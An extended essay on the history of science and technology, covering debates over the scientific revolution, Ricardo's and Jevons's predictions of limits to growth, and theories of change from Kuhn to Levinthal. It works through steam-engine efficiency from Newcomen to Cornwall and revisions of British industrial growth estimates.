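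In a published exchange with Hacking, Cohen questioned both examples. Hacking replied that this did not affect their disagreement, which was about whether anyone should settle such questions by looking for a word. Hacking has the better argument. The four witnesses are also less independent than they seem, because today's chemists learned their history from textbooks by people who had read Lavoisier. Inferring anything from a word's absence is also risky, since even a very thorough search can miss an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Cohen overlooked the French natural philosopher Émilie Du Châtelet, who distinguished scientific from political revolutions in 1740.

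Cohen also found four stages in every scientific revolution: someone has a new idea, writes it down privately, makes it public, and persuades enough colleagues to work in the new way. Hacking replied that a better mousetrap goes through the same stages.

The scientific revolution of the seventeenth century does badly on a strict test that requires people at the time to have called it a revolution, because its first and most important witnesses hardly ever used that word, though they constantly used "new". Physics and astronomy do pass a test of whether the state of the sciences changed, since an astronomer trained in 1543 would have found the *Principia* unlike anything he had been taught to do.

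### Wootton and the new words

In *The Invention of Science* (2015), David Wootton looked for evidence of the scientific revolution in the words people used while writing about other things. He dates the revolution from 1572, when Tycho Brahe saw a new star, to 1704, when Newton published his experiments on light.

Wootton's most ambitious example is the word "discovery". According to Science News' *Historian puts new spin on scientific revolution*, he found that European languages before Columbus had verbs for discovering, but only in the sense of finding a worm under a rock. Scholars thought the ancients had set out everything worth knowing. Columbus's voyages showed that Ptolemy, the greatest ancient geographer, had been badly wrong about the earth. Wootton told New Humanist that people then began to reward innovators by naming things after them. America was named after Amerigo Vespucci,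 and he says nobody called the theorem about right-angled triangles "Pythagoras's" until after that.

Other words came from existing professions. "Fact" and "evidence" were legal terms. A fact was originally a deed, as it still is in "accessory after the fact", and a jury had to decide whether someone had done it. "Theory" and "hypothesis" came from astronomy. Wootton argues that these words, along with "experiment", acquired their modern meanings in the seventeenth century and have kept them, and that people could use them to do new things. On his account, Newton could propose universal gravitation because he had the idea of a theory, which claims less than a proof but more than a working guess. Many French philosophers rejected universal gravitation because Descartes had persuaded them that one body could not act on another at a distance.

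The new vocabulary is in one respect better evidence than a manifesto like Power's, which was worded to impress readers. Nobody decided what "fact" would come to mean, and a writer who uses an ordinary word is not boasting. If a whole vocabulary for inquiry settled within about a century, and people still use it, that is good evidence that inquiry changed in kind.

However, people can have an idea without having a word for it. In the first century AD, Pliny the Elder filled several pages of his *Natural History* with the names of people who had supposedly been the first to find or invent things. Wootton himself makes a similar point about science. Some historians argue that there was no science in the seventeenth century because "scientist" is a nineteenth-century word. In comments published by the science writer Philip Ball (2015), Wootton replies that the French founded an Academy of Sciences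 in 1666 and that the poet John Dryden already wrote of "science" in a sense we would recognise. That reply is reasonable, but it means that scientists could exist before the word did, so Wootton needs another reason to think that discovery could not. His best argument is that before printing and the voyages, even someone as able as Archimedes had few successors who built on his work.

The historian Dmitri Levitin, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in 2016, objected that Bacon, Descartes and other outsiders liked to boast of their own novelty, and that historians have learned not to take them at their word. Bacon claimed to follow the early Greek philosophers, especially Democritus, who had taught that everything consists of atoms. Boyle repeatedly related his discoveries to ancient chemistry. Edmond Halley learned Arabic to reconstruct a lost book by Apollonius, a Greek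 geometer of the third century BC. Even Power, who wanted to throw out the rubbish, wrote his friends long letters about the history of Greek and Near Eastern astronomy. Levitin also cites the historian Renée Raphael, who found that Jesuit professors had worked the results of *Two New Sciences* into their teaching by traditional, bookish methods. In his view, change came because the universities could absorb it, without a few outsiders having to overthrow them.

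Levitin is persuasive about how much these people cared for ancient learning. He goes too far when he says it did not occur to them that their work might lie outside the ancient traditions, since Power describes the work in almost those terms. Moderns sometimes claimed to be doing something new and sometimes claimed ancient ancestors. Novelty attracted patrons and readers, while an ancient ancestor gave some protection against the charge that the Utrecht professors brought against Descartes. A historian can therefore make the same man look like a revolutionary or a restorer by quoting only one kind of passage. Levitin and Wootton agree on a more important point, that new observations changed people's minds. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system could not produce, and this did more to end belief in that system than any announcement of a new age.

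Lorraine Daston's studies of early modern facts, which she began publishing in 1991, long before Wootton's book, raise a different difficulty. She found that seventeenth-century natural philosophers were especially interested in strange and singular facts, such as monstrous births and stones that glowed in the dark, which were valuable because they did not fit Aristotle's generalisations. In 1672, for example, Boyle published a report about some veal that shone in a dark larder. On Daston's account, facts did not become the plain, regular and repeatable things we now think of until the eighteenth century. If she is right, "fact" was still a new tool in Boyle's time, as Wootton says, but people went on changing it for several generations.

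Wootton argues that historians of science produce small studies that never add up to a larger account. He quotes Daston, a historian of science herself, who in 2009 described the field's recent work as "a swarm of microhistories". His criticism seems fair, but a historian can still use a small study to correct a large claim about one word.

### Counting words in printed books

Quotations from seventeenth-century books can be found to support either side, so some economists count words instead. Usually, a computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "planet", "motion" and "orbit", then measures how much of each group every book contains. Researchers can follow the results over centuries without choosing which authors to quote.

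In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (2026), Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues analysed 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that the language of science and the language of religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Books that combined the language of science with that of political economy, as economics was then called, became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment, and books that used the language of industry did so from the eighteenth century.

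These dates are rather late for Wootton, since Newton had been dead for more than twenty years by the middle of the eighteenth century. An earlier version of the study by Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2023), based on 173,031 works, had put the start of the separation in the seventeenth century, which fits his account better. The newer version replaces that date and uses about 50% more works. But because the date moved from one century to the next between drafts, the result is not yet firm enough to settle which century mattered.

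Wootton also wants to know when a small group of people acquired new ideas, whereas a count of words in everything printed shows when those ideas had spread far enough to affect ordinary books. A lag of several decades between the two would not be surprising. Counting works especially poorly for old words that took on new senses, because a computer counts "fact" in a murder trial of 1550 the same way as in a report on the air-pump. Context helps to separate the senses, but someone still has to check the results.

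### Economists who expected growth to end

The historian E. A. Wrigley pointed out that some intelligent, well-informed witnesses to the Industrial Revolution badly misjudged it. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo founded modern economics during it, and all three expected growth to end.

Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that once a country had acquired all the riches its soil, climate and position allowed, it could advance no further, and its wages and profits would probably both be very low. Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, so most people would find it hard to keep any gain in living standards. Ricardo set out the most exact argument for such limits in 1817.

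His reasoning works like this. Suppose a farm worker's wages come to 60 bushels of grain a year, the least he can live on. On the best land he grows 100 bushels, so the farmer keeps 40. As the population rises, farmers have to cultivate poorer land where a worker grows 90 bushels, then 80, then 70. Farmers compete for the better fields and bid up the rent, until the farmer on good land keeps no more than the farmer on the worst land in use. Profits therefore fall everywhere from 40 bushels per worker to 30, 20 and 10. Manufacturers' profits fall too, because they must pay higher wages as food becomes more expensive. When the worst land in use yields only 60 bushels, there is no profit left, and nobody has a reason to invest.

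Ricardo knew that better machinery and farming could interrupt this decline. If a new plough raises every yield by a tenth, land that gave 60 bushels gives 66, and the farmer makes a profit of 6. But the next grade of land, which would have given 50, gives only 55 and is still not worth farming. A single improvement therefore only postpones the end. To avoid it altogether, an economy would have to keep improving faster than the land got worse, and no country had yet managed that for long.

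In Wrigley's explanation, the three economists correctly described the world they had inherited. Almost everything people used came from plants or from animals that ate them: food, wool, leather, timber, charcoal for smelting iron, and oats for the horses that pulled carts and ploughs. The land could produce only a limited amount of these each year. Coal changed this because it came from plants that had grown hundreds of millions of years earlier. Wrigley estimated that an acre of woodland could supply about as much heat each year as one ton of coal. Britain mined roughly 15 million tons in 1800, so replacing that coal with firewood would have taken some 15 million acres, about a quarter of the island.

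The economists did notice coal. Smith remarked that British manufactures had settled mainly in the coal counties. Coal was the main exception to his own argument, but he explained the pattern largely by wages, which could be lower where cheap fuel reduced the cost of living. He added that glassmakers and metalworkers needed coal for their trades.

The three are not equally to blame. Watt's steam engine went into commercial use only in the year *The Wealth of Nations* came out, so Smith failed to predict something that had barely begun. Ricardo, writing four decades later, had far less excuse. All three were largely right about the past, since earlier spells of growth had faded, but they were wrong to judge from it how long the changes around them would last.

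Other people at the time were more impressed by Britain's progress. Patrick Colquhoun, a Scottish merchant and magistrate who collected statistics, wrote in 1814 that nobody could contemplate thirty years of progress in British manufactures without astonishment. He had no theory to match Ricardo's, but he was looking at the factories, which turned out to be more useful for judging the change. A historian could conclude from the best economic minds of 1817 that Britain was approaching a limit, or from Colquhoun that it had entered a new age, and could not have known from the testimony alone which to believe.

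A later economist, William Stanley Jevons, did put coal at the centre of his argument and still expected growth to falter. In *The Coal Question* (1865) he calculated that if British coal consumption kept rising by 3.5 percent a year, it would go from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961. He thought this impossible and concluded that the country's rapid progress could not last. He was right about coal, whose output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913. But the British economy kept growing, increasingly on oil, which Jevons had dismissed as a substitute for coal.

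## Theories of how science and technology change

Ricardo assumed that any single improvement in farming would only postpone the end of growth. This theory of how techniques change led him to misjudge what was happening around him. Historians also rely on such theories, often without saying so. A historian who expects knowledge to advance by upheavals will find one in the *Principia*, while one who expects it to develop gradually from earlier work will notice how much Newton owed to others.

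### Kuhn's cycle

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. He argued that sciences go through a repeating cycle. Researchers in a field share what he called a paradigm. This is an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that they take as a model for their own work, together with the theories, methods and standards that go with it. Most researchers then do "normal science", which Kuhn compared to solving puzzles. They measure things more exactly or extend the theory to new cases, and if they fail, their colleagues blame them rather than the theory.

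Researchers tolerate most results that don't fit the paradigm, often for decades, and expect somebody to explain these anomalies eventually. But if nobody can explain an important one, people lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, in which rival versions of the theory multiply and researchers argue about first principles. The crisis ends when enough of them, often the younger ones, adopt a new paradigm, and normal science begins again. Kuhn called the old and new paradigms "incommensurable". He meant that their supporters have no fully neutral way to judge between them, because the two sides use some of the same words in different senses and disagree about which problems matter.

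People often cite Kuhn as an authority for the scientific revolution, but he described many revolutions, most of them small. At first he accepted, much as Butterfield had, that each science had a founding revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave up this idea because even the quarrelling schools before a mature science had paradigms. He also held that revolutions would continue for as long as research did. In a 1969 postscript, he added that a revolution might involve a community of a hundred specialists, sometimes fewer than twenty-five, and might go unnoticed by everyone else.

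One of Kuhn's minor examples is the discovery of Uranus, which he describes in the book's chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*. Between 1690 and 1781 astronomers saw Uranus at least seventeen times and took it for a star. One of the best observers saw it on four nights running in 1769 and did not notice that it moved. In 1781 William Herschel, using a better telescope, noticed that it had a visible disc and announced that he had found a comet. Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet only after months of failed attempts to fit its motion to a comet's path. Kuhn thought this change of view helped astronomers to find twenty asteroids in the first half of the nineteenth century, though he admitted that the evidence was equivocal. The story fits his cycle rather badly, because nobody had regarded the earlier sightings as anomalies and there was no crisis before the discovery.

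Kuhn warned that people's own accounts would seldom reveal a change of paradigm. Someone who came to accept Copernicus's system would say that he had once mistaken the moon for a planet, not that the moon used to be a planet and was now a satellite. Kuhn therefore looked for changes in what people did. In the half-century after Copernicus's book, European astronomers began to report new stars, and comets farther away than the moon, using instruments as simple as a piece of thread. Kuhn doubted that the timing was an accident. Chinese astronomers, who had never believed that the heavens were unchangeable, had recorded new stars long before.

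The comets are better evidence for Kuhn than the exploding stars, because there had been plenty of comets all along. Exploding stars visible to the naked eye appeared in 1572 and 1604, but the last well-recorded one before them was in 1181, so Europeans had had almost none to overlook for nearly four centuries.

### Toulmin's alternative

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin accepted that science changes deeply. He wrote of "ideals of natural order", assumptions so basic that people hardly notice them, such as what a body does when nothing disturbs it. Aristotle thought an earthly body would come to rest in its natural place, and Newton thought it would keep moving in a straight line. But Toulmin did not believe that anyone tears down a whole science and rebuilds it. He and June Goodfield wrote in 1961, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that thorough-going revolutions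 in science "are just about out of the question".

In *Human Understanding* (1972), Toulmin proposed that sciences change as species do. A science contains a population of ideas. Researchers keep proposing variants, and their colleagues adopt the few that solve problems better than existing ideas. This may gradually replace the whole population over several generations. Astronomers at Wittenberg, for example, took up the parts of Copernicus's work that got rid of the equant but left out the moving earth. They should not have been able to do this if people must accept or reject a paradigm as a whole.

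Toulmin also thought that Kuhn was defining revolutions out of existence. Toulmin compared Kuhn to the geologists who had explained the earth's rocks by a few enormous catastrophes. As they studied more rocks, they needed more and smaller catastrophes, until they could hardly tell a catastrophe from ordinary erosion. If a revolution can involve twenty-five people and happen every few years, it looks much like one of Toulmin's variants.

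Toulmin and Kuhn still disagreed about how researchers decide whether to accept a change. Toulmin thought that researchers on both sides of even a large change could usually give reasons the other side would recognise, while Kuhn thought that such reasons were not enough to settle the matter. They were closer on the overall pattern of change than the words "revolution" and "evolution" suggest. In the last pages of his book, Kuhn compared the growth of science to Darwin's evolution, which has no goal. He later likened revolutions to the splitting of one species into two, because they often divide one specialty into two.

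### Where new machines come from

Engineers can usually compare an old machine with a new one by what each costs and does, so incommensurability matters less in technology. They disagree more about whether any machine is really new.

The American historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that every artefact descends from an earlier one. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which Americans long treated as a stroke of genius, had a forerunner in the Indian *charkha*, a pair of hand-turned rollers that squeezed the seeds out of cotton. Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831 had a bar that rocked up and down like the beam of a steam engine. Basalla thought people overlook these origins because they forget the earlier artefacts, because national pride favours lone inventors, and because patent law rewards anyone who can present his work as new. He also argued that far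 more variants appear than a society can use, and that people choose among them for military and cultural reasons as well as economic ones.

Technology could change quickly even if Basalla is right that new artifacts descend from earlier ones. A machine may be based on an earlier one and still do ten times as much work. Mokyr calls a radically new idea without a clear precedent a macroinvention, and a small step that improves, adapts or lowers the cost of an existing technique a microinvention. He defines both by how new the technique is, not by its economic effect, so a microinvention can have a large effect and a macroinvention a small one. The hot-air balloon, for example, was radically new in 1783 but had little effect on the economy.

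In Mokyr's account, each kind of invention depends on the other. A macroinvention is usually crude, and it takes many microinventions to make it worth buying. Microinventions produce most of the gains, but each is harder to find than the last, so progress slows until someone comes up with a new macroinvention to improve. Microinventions also respond to prices and effort, whereas macroinventions depend more on luck and on particular people. His account is compatible with an evolutionary view, and Mokyr (1998) defended using evolutionary models for technology.

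Edward Constant, another historian of technology, adapted Kuhn instead. In Kuhn's account, scientists change paradigms after the old one has run into trouble. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Constant found that the inventors of the jet engine had begun while propeller aircraft were still getting faster. By the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft should be able to fly at close to the speed of sound, but that a propeller would not drive it that fast. Constant called this a presumptive anomaly, a failure that engineers infer from science before anyone has encountered it.

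The tip of a propeller 3 metres across, turning 25 times a second, moves around its circle at π × 3 × 25, or about 236 metres a second. It also moves forward with the aircraft, so at a flying speed of 100 metres a second its total speed is √(236² + 100²), or about 256 metres a second. At a flying speed of 200 metres a second, the tip moves at about 309 metres a second, which is faster than sound travels in the cold air ten kilometres up. Shock waves then form at the tips and waste the engine's power. A stronger piston engine cannot solve this, because the propeller causes the problem.

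Theory also suggested that engineers could build much better turbines and compressors than the existing ones. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently developed jet engines, and an aircraft with Ohain's engine flew in August 1939. But piston engines kept improving, and air forces used them for most of the fighting in the Second World War. Anyone who judged the piston engine by its performance in 1935 would have seen no reason to replace it.

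### An old technique in a new use

Daniel Levinthal, who studies business strategy, tried to reconcile the gradual view with the sudden one by borrowing the idea of punctuated equilibrium, which the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. They argued that most species change little for long periods, and that new forms arise fairly quickly when a small population becomes isolated in a different environment. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) argues that the critical event in technology is likewise the application of an existing technique to a new use, rather than a transformation of the technique itself. The new users judge it by different standards and may have far more money to spend on it. Under these conditions, a new form may develop and then spread to other uses.

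His example is wireless. In the late 1880s the German physicist Heinrich Hertz made electromagnetic waves with an electric spark and detected them with a loop of wire a few metres away. He was testing a theory and wanted good measurements, so he had no interest in range. In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi used similar equipment, with a more sensitive detector, to send telegraph signals. Ships at sea could not use cables, so shipowners and navies would pay for range. By the end of 1901 Marconi had claimed to have received a signal across the Atlantic.

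To carry a voice, a transmitter has to produce a continuous wave rather than a series of bursts, so engineers who wanted wireless telephones developed new transmitters and the vacuum tube. Broadcasting, which began in earnest around 1920, at first needed little more than a wireless telephone with many people listening. But manufacturers soon made receivers cheap and easy to tune, because millions of households would buy one that was.

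The equipment did not change much at the moment of each of these changes of use, and the large technical changes came later. A historian of the devices can therefore trace an unbroken line from Hertz's loop to the living-room radio, even though a historian of the telegraph business will find a sudden new competitor. Levinthal explains why both are right, and attributes the change to the new customers and their money.

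### The steam engine from Newcomen to Cornwall

The steam engine is a good case for testing these theories because engineers began measuring its performance early. Watt measured an engine's duty, the number of pounds of water it raises by one foot for each bushel of coal it burns. An engine with a duty of 9.45 million could raise 94,500 pounds of water, about 42 tons, by 100 feet with one bushel.

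The steam engine's line of descent is unusually clear. In 1690 Denis Papin, who had worked for Robert Boyle, described a cylinder with a little water in the bottom and a piston above it. He heated the cylinder until steam pushed the piston up, then let it cool. The steam turned back to water, leaving a near-vacuum, and outside air pressure drove the piston down. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built an engine on this principle that could pump water out of a mine. He boiled the water in a separate boiler and cooled the steam by spraying cold water into the cylinder. James Watt later moved the cooling to a separate vessel as well. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, treats this sequence as the gradual separation of three jobs that Papin's cylinder had done alone, which were boiling the water, cooling the steam and moving the piston.

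Engine builders then did little for half a century to make Newcomen's engine use coal more efficiently. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, judged that the engine was nearly as perfect by about 1720 as it was just before John Smeaton began working on it in the late 1760s. It became cheaper and more powerful over that time, as makers changed from brass cylinders to iron ones. A table of 1721 listed cylinders up to 40 inches across, and by 1775 Smeaton was building one of 72 inches. Because the air presses on the whole area of the piston, the larger cylinder gave more than three times the force.

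Smeaton, a civil engineer, surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769. Their duty averaged 5.59 million and ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million. He built a small engine at his house, varied one part at a time, and worked out the best proportions. An engine he built in 1772 reached 9.45 million. Pole could not name anything Smeaton had added to the machine.

Watt had started on the problem several years earlier, while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine for the University of Glasgow. He first tried small changes, making a cylinder of wood, which holds heat better than metal, and measuring out just enough cold water to condense the steam. But he could not save fuel without losing power. If he kept the cylinder hot, some of the sprayed water boiled in the vacuum and the new steam pushed back against the piston, while cooling it properly meant heating it again at every stroke.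 In 1765 he saw that he could avoid this choice by letting the steam rush into a second, cold vessel and condense there while the cylinder stayed hot.

Watt took eleven years to get full-sized engines to work, with help from a machine that the ironmaster John Wilkinson had built for boring cylinders accurately. Smeaton doubted the first reports, so around 1778 he tested two of Watt's engines himself. He measured about 18 million for one and 18.5 million for the other, and concluded that they did twice as much as his own.

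Watt's best early customers were the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, which had to bring in their coal by sea. An unverified account of seventeen of his engines there in 1793 gives an average duty of 19.6 million. The best, at Herland, reached about 27 million in 1798. Pole repeats a report that Watt examined this engine, called it perfect and said nobody should expect further improvement.

When Watt's patent ran out in 1800, the Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from him and his partner Matthew Boulton, and for about a decade they neglected the engines they had. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers appointed one of themselves, Joel Lean, to publish every engine's design and duty (the work it did per bushel of coal) each month. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, explains why they were willing to help their rivals. Investors usually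 held shares in several mines, so they gained when the whole district pumped more cheaply, and engineers who moved from job to job wanted their successes known. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure steam engine, which he did not patent. Steam entered the cylinder for only part of the stroke and did the rest of the work by expanding.

Lean's average was 19.3 million in 1812, 28.2 million in 1821 and 48.7 million in 1838. Writing a few years later, Pole put the best engines at over 100 million. He listed changes such as larger boilers, higher pressures, better pump parts and great care to prevent heat loss. He found it hard to say "when, how, or by whom" the engineers had made each one.

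### How much of the gain was Watt's

The best engines improved more than thirteenfold, from 7.44 million to about 100 million. Even if Watt's condenser accounts for the whole difference between Smeaton's engines and Watt's engines of 1778, its share of the total improvement depends on how that share is calculated.

| Step | Best duty (millions) | Multiplied by | Share of added duty | Share of coal saved | Share of the multiplication |
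|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's proportions, 1772 | 7.4 to 9.5 | 1.3 | 2% | 23% | 9% |
| Watt's early engines, about 1778 | 9.5 to 18 | 1.9 | 9% | 40% | 25% |
| Watt's engines by 1798 | 18 to 27 | 1.5 | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| Cornish engines, by about 1844 | 27 to 100 | 3.7 | 79% | 22% | 50% |

The first set of shares divides the increase in duty, and it favours whoever came last. The second divides the coal saved by a mine owner with a fixed amount of water to pump. To do 1,000 million foot-pounds of work, he would burn 134 bushels in the best engine of 1769, 106 in Smeaton's, 56 in an early Watt engine, 37 in the engine at Herland and 10 in the best Cornish engine. Of the 124 bushels saved in total, Watt's condenser saved 50, more than any other step. The last set uses logarithms to count equal percentage gains equally, whenever they came, so each of two successive doublings counts as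 half of a quadrupling. That seems the fairest way to compare inventors who started with engines of different efficiency, and it gives Watt's first engines a quarter of the total improvement.

The measurements are rough. A bushel is a measure of volume, and a bushel of the Welsh coal burned in Cornish mines weighed 94 pounds, compared with 84 for Newcastle coal. Converting all the figures to an 84-pound bushel changes the condenser's share by only about one percentage point. A figure of 100 million probably describes a very good engine in a good month, since the highest yearly average among Lean's engines in the 1830s was about 92 million.

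A larger uncertainty is how much the condenser contributed by itself. Watt's engine also had a closed top, a steam jacket around the cylinder and steam instead of air to push the piston, and Wilkinson's boring reduced the leaks. Smeaton asked permission to fit separate condensers to his own engines, which would have isolated their effect. The closest comparison is with William Symington's engine, which condensed the steam at the bottom of the cylinder, beneath a second, floating piston. In trials at a Scottish lead mine in 1791, two of Symington's engines achieved 16.6 and 17.1 million, and two of Watt's achieved 22.2 and 20.5 million. So most of the gain came from keeping the hot and cold parts separate, and there was more than one way to do this, though Symington had studied Watt's engine and rebuilt one.

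The choice of baseline affected how much customers paid, because Boulton and Watt charged them a third of what they saved on coal. Boulton and Watt calculated the saving against two old engines with a duty of 7.04 million foot-pounds per bushel, which left out Smeaton's improvements. For the same 1,000 million foot-pounds of work, this made the saving 86 bushels instead of 50. Pole prints Watt's explanation to Smeaton that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines", and adds that the miners had agreed to the terms.

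"Small improvements" is also a loose description of the Cornish gains. Trevithick claimed, in a letter reproduced on Grace's Guide, that one of his high-pressure engines reached a duty of 40 million soon after he built it in 1811 or 1812. He was selling engines and may have exaggerated, but if the claim is true, he raised the best duty by nearly half in one step. The best yearly figure rose sharply again between 1826 and 1828, from 45.2 million to 76.8 million. But ordinary attention to an engine could also improve it greatly. A Boulton and Watt engine at Stray Park went from 16 million to 32 million within three years of its first appearance in Lean's reports, as large a proportional gain as the one Smeaton credited to Watt.

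### Testing the theories

The steam engine gives Mokyr's account mixed support. As Mokyr would expect, Watt's trials with wooden cylinders and measured jets failed, and solving the problem took a new idea. But progress in duty stalled after 1720 even though engineers had not exhausted Newcomen's design. Smeaton later got at least a quarter more out of it without a new part, and apparently nobody had tried systematically before. In Cornwall the average duty was no higher in 1812 than in 1793, probably because the patent stopped rivals from building on Watt's work, and then because of neglect. Average duty then grew by 3.6 percent a year for a quarter of a century. Whether this fits the theory depends on whether high-pressure steam counts as a macroinvention, and it is too easy to choose the answer that fits after seeing the figures.

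Levinthal's account has the advantage that historians can test it against the order of events. It fits the steam engines that Boulton and Watt built to drive machinery. In June 1781 Boulton wrote to Watt that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "Steam Mill Mad". Mill owners needed smooth turning motion more than economy, and between 1781 and 1788 Watt supplied a gear to turn a shaft, a piston that steam drove in both directions, and a governor to keep the speed steady. Of the 496 engines the firm had built by 1800, 62 percent were built to drive machinery. The condenser is a counterexample, because it was a large technical change from the start, and Watt thought of it in 1765 while trying to improve an engine for its existing use, pumping.

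Constant was writing about aircraft, but his idea fits Watt surprisingly well. Newcomen's engine was reliable and selling well when Watt compared it with an ideal engine that would use exactly one cylinderful of steam per stroke, and saw how far it fell short. Constant would be wrong about a case if the radical work had begun only after the old machine stopped improving, which historians can check in notebooks and patents.

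It is much harder to imagine evidence against Basalla's principle. A historian who looks for an ancestor nearly always finds one, as those who looked for medieval forerunners of Galileo did. The principle is a useful corrective to stories of lone genius, but it rules out very little, and both tiny and enormous changes can satisfy it.

Kuhn's model has a similar weakness when nobody says in advance how big a paradigm is. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, he discusses Galileo's study of the pendulum. An Aristotelian saw a stone on a string as a heavy body falling with difficulty to its lowest point. Galileo saw a body that almost repeats the same motion for ever, and its regularity impressed him so much that he reported the same timing for swings of up to 90 degrees, although a swing that wide takes about 18 percent longer than a small one. This looks like a break, but Kuhn adds that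 Galileo had learned the theory of impetus, that Oresme had already described a swinging stone in a similar way, and that impetus was itself a new paradigm of the fourteenth century. Duhem could have accepted nearly every fact in this account and called it continuity. The account can contain one revolution, two or none, depending on whether the unit is a theory of motion, a university tradition or one man's way of seeing.

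Whether steam power changed suddenly or gradually also depends on what is measured. The duty of the best engine in Britain jumped with Watt, doubling within six years of Smeaton's improved engine. In Cornwall, the trend in average duty changed after 1812. Average duty rose by about 3 percent a year from Smeaton's survey to 1838, and a historian who had only those two end points might call that steady evolution. None of these figures measures what steam added to national growth, which also depended on how many engines people built and what they used them for. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field 1994) makes the same point as Mokyr's two-sector example, that a smooth national total can conceal sharp breaks in particular trades. A theory of technological change can therefore fail a test only if its author has said whether it describes the national total or particular trades.

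## Economic growth in the Industrial Revolution and over the long run

Britain had no official figures for national output during the Industrial Revolution and held its first census only in 1801, so economic historians have had to estimate output from parish registers, customs ledgers, tax returns and wage books. Since the 1960s they have cut their estimates of growth between 1780 and 1830 by about a third, and have found more growth in the centuries before.

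### Why the estimates fell

The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first full set of growth estimates in 1962. In their figures, growth quickened in the 1740s and again, more sharply, in the 1780s and 1790s. They found no break in the 1760s and 1770s, the decades to which earlier writers had often dated the start of rapid growth. Crafts and Harley published their lower figures in the 1980s and restated them together in 1992.

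| Growth of total output (percent a year) | Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1801–31 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Output almost quadrupled between 1780 and 1831 at Deane and Cole's rates, but grew about 2.4-fold at the lower rates. If the economy was the same size in 1831 in both cases, the lower rates imply that Britain produced over 60 percent more in 1780 than Deane and Cole thought, and that more of the growth came before 1780.

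In *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, an essay on Deane and Cole's book of that name, Harley explains what went wrong with their eighteenth-century figures. Deane and Cole had little direct evidence of what people produced. Farming and services made up nearly three-quarters of their index in 1700, and they assumed that both grew mainly in line with population. For industries that traded abroad, they added up the official values of imports and exports. Their growth rate rises in the 1740s because population growth does, and in the 1780s because foreign trade does. Harley thinks they came close to circular reasoning when they went on to explain growth by population and trade.

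They should have noticed that their own chapter on textiles seems to conflict with their index. The chapter shows textile output rising by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while the index shows manufacturing as a whole more than doubling. Textiles were the most celebrated growth industry of the age, so it is hard to see how both figures could be right.

For the nineteenth century, Deane and Cole estimated incomes in pounds and then adjusted them for price changes, using an unsuitable index. An index that exaggerates a fall in prices also exaggerates growth. If incomes in pounds stay the same while prices fall by 20 percent, real output rises by 25 percent (1/0.8 = 1.25). If the index shows a 30 percent fall instead, the estimated rise is 43 percent (1/0.7 = 1.43).

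### The weight of cotton

Between 1770 and 1815 the output of cotton goods rose by 2,200 percent and that of iron by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 percent. Estimates of total industrial growth therefore depend heavily on the weights of cotton and iron. For an older index, the German economist Walther Hoffmann had no data on many industries, so he assumed that they had grown at the average rate of the rest. This doubled the effective weights of cotton and iron from 6 to 12 percent each.

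If a sector that makes up 5 percent of output grows by 8 percent a year and everything else grows by 1 percent, total output grows by 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.35 percent. If the fast sector makes up 10 percent of output, the total grows by 1.7 percent. Doubling the fast sector's weight adds 0.35 of a percentage point, which is half the gap between the two estimates for 1780–1801.

As in Mokyr's two-sector example, growth in total output speeds up even if each sector grows at a constant rate. After thirty years, the faster-growing sector makes up 28 percent of output, and total output is growing by 3 percent a year.

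Nobody living at the start of this process could have detected it in the national total, even with perfect statistics, because harvests and wars moved output up and down from year to year. If annual growth varies at random around its average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an average over twenty-five years is uncertain by about 3/√25, or 0.6 of a point. The fast sector initially raised total growth by only 0.35 of a point above the 1 percent rate of the rest of the economy, which is less than that uncertainty.

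The prices used to add goods together also affect how large the revolution appears, because cotton cloth became much cheaper. In a hypothetical economy, cotton makes up 5 of every 100 pounds of output. Cotton output then rises tenfold and its price falls by two-thirds, while other output doubles at unchanged prices. At the old prices, total output rises from 100 to 240 pounds, or by 140 percent. At the new prices, it rises by only 114 percent, because each yard of cotton counts for less. Both figures are valid measures of growth.

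### Berg and Hudson's objection

Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, protested that economic historians were losing sight of what was new. They traced the gradual view back to J. H. Clapham, who in the 1920s and 1930s had challenged the idea of a radical change within a set period. They argued that national totals average out the changes that made the period revolutionary. Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire grew very fast while some older textile districts in the south and east declined. Much of the new work fell to women and children, whom the records often miss. They also objected to dividing the economy into a modern sector and a stagnant traditional one, because workshops without steam engines had also changed their tools, products and organisation.

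Deane and Cole's own work on parish registers supports the argument about regions. Harley notes that baptisms exceeded burials by unusually wide margins in the industrial north, especially the north-west. But uneven growth doesn't make the national average wrong. National output grows by 1.4 percent whether every region grows at that rate or one region with a fifth of output grows by 4 percent and the rest by 0.75 percent. Berg and Hudson's point is that these would be very different countries to live in, and Crafts and Harley never claimed otherwise.

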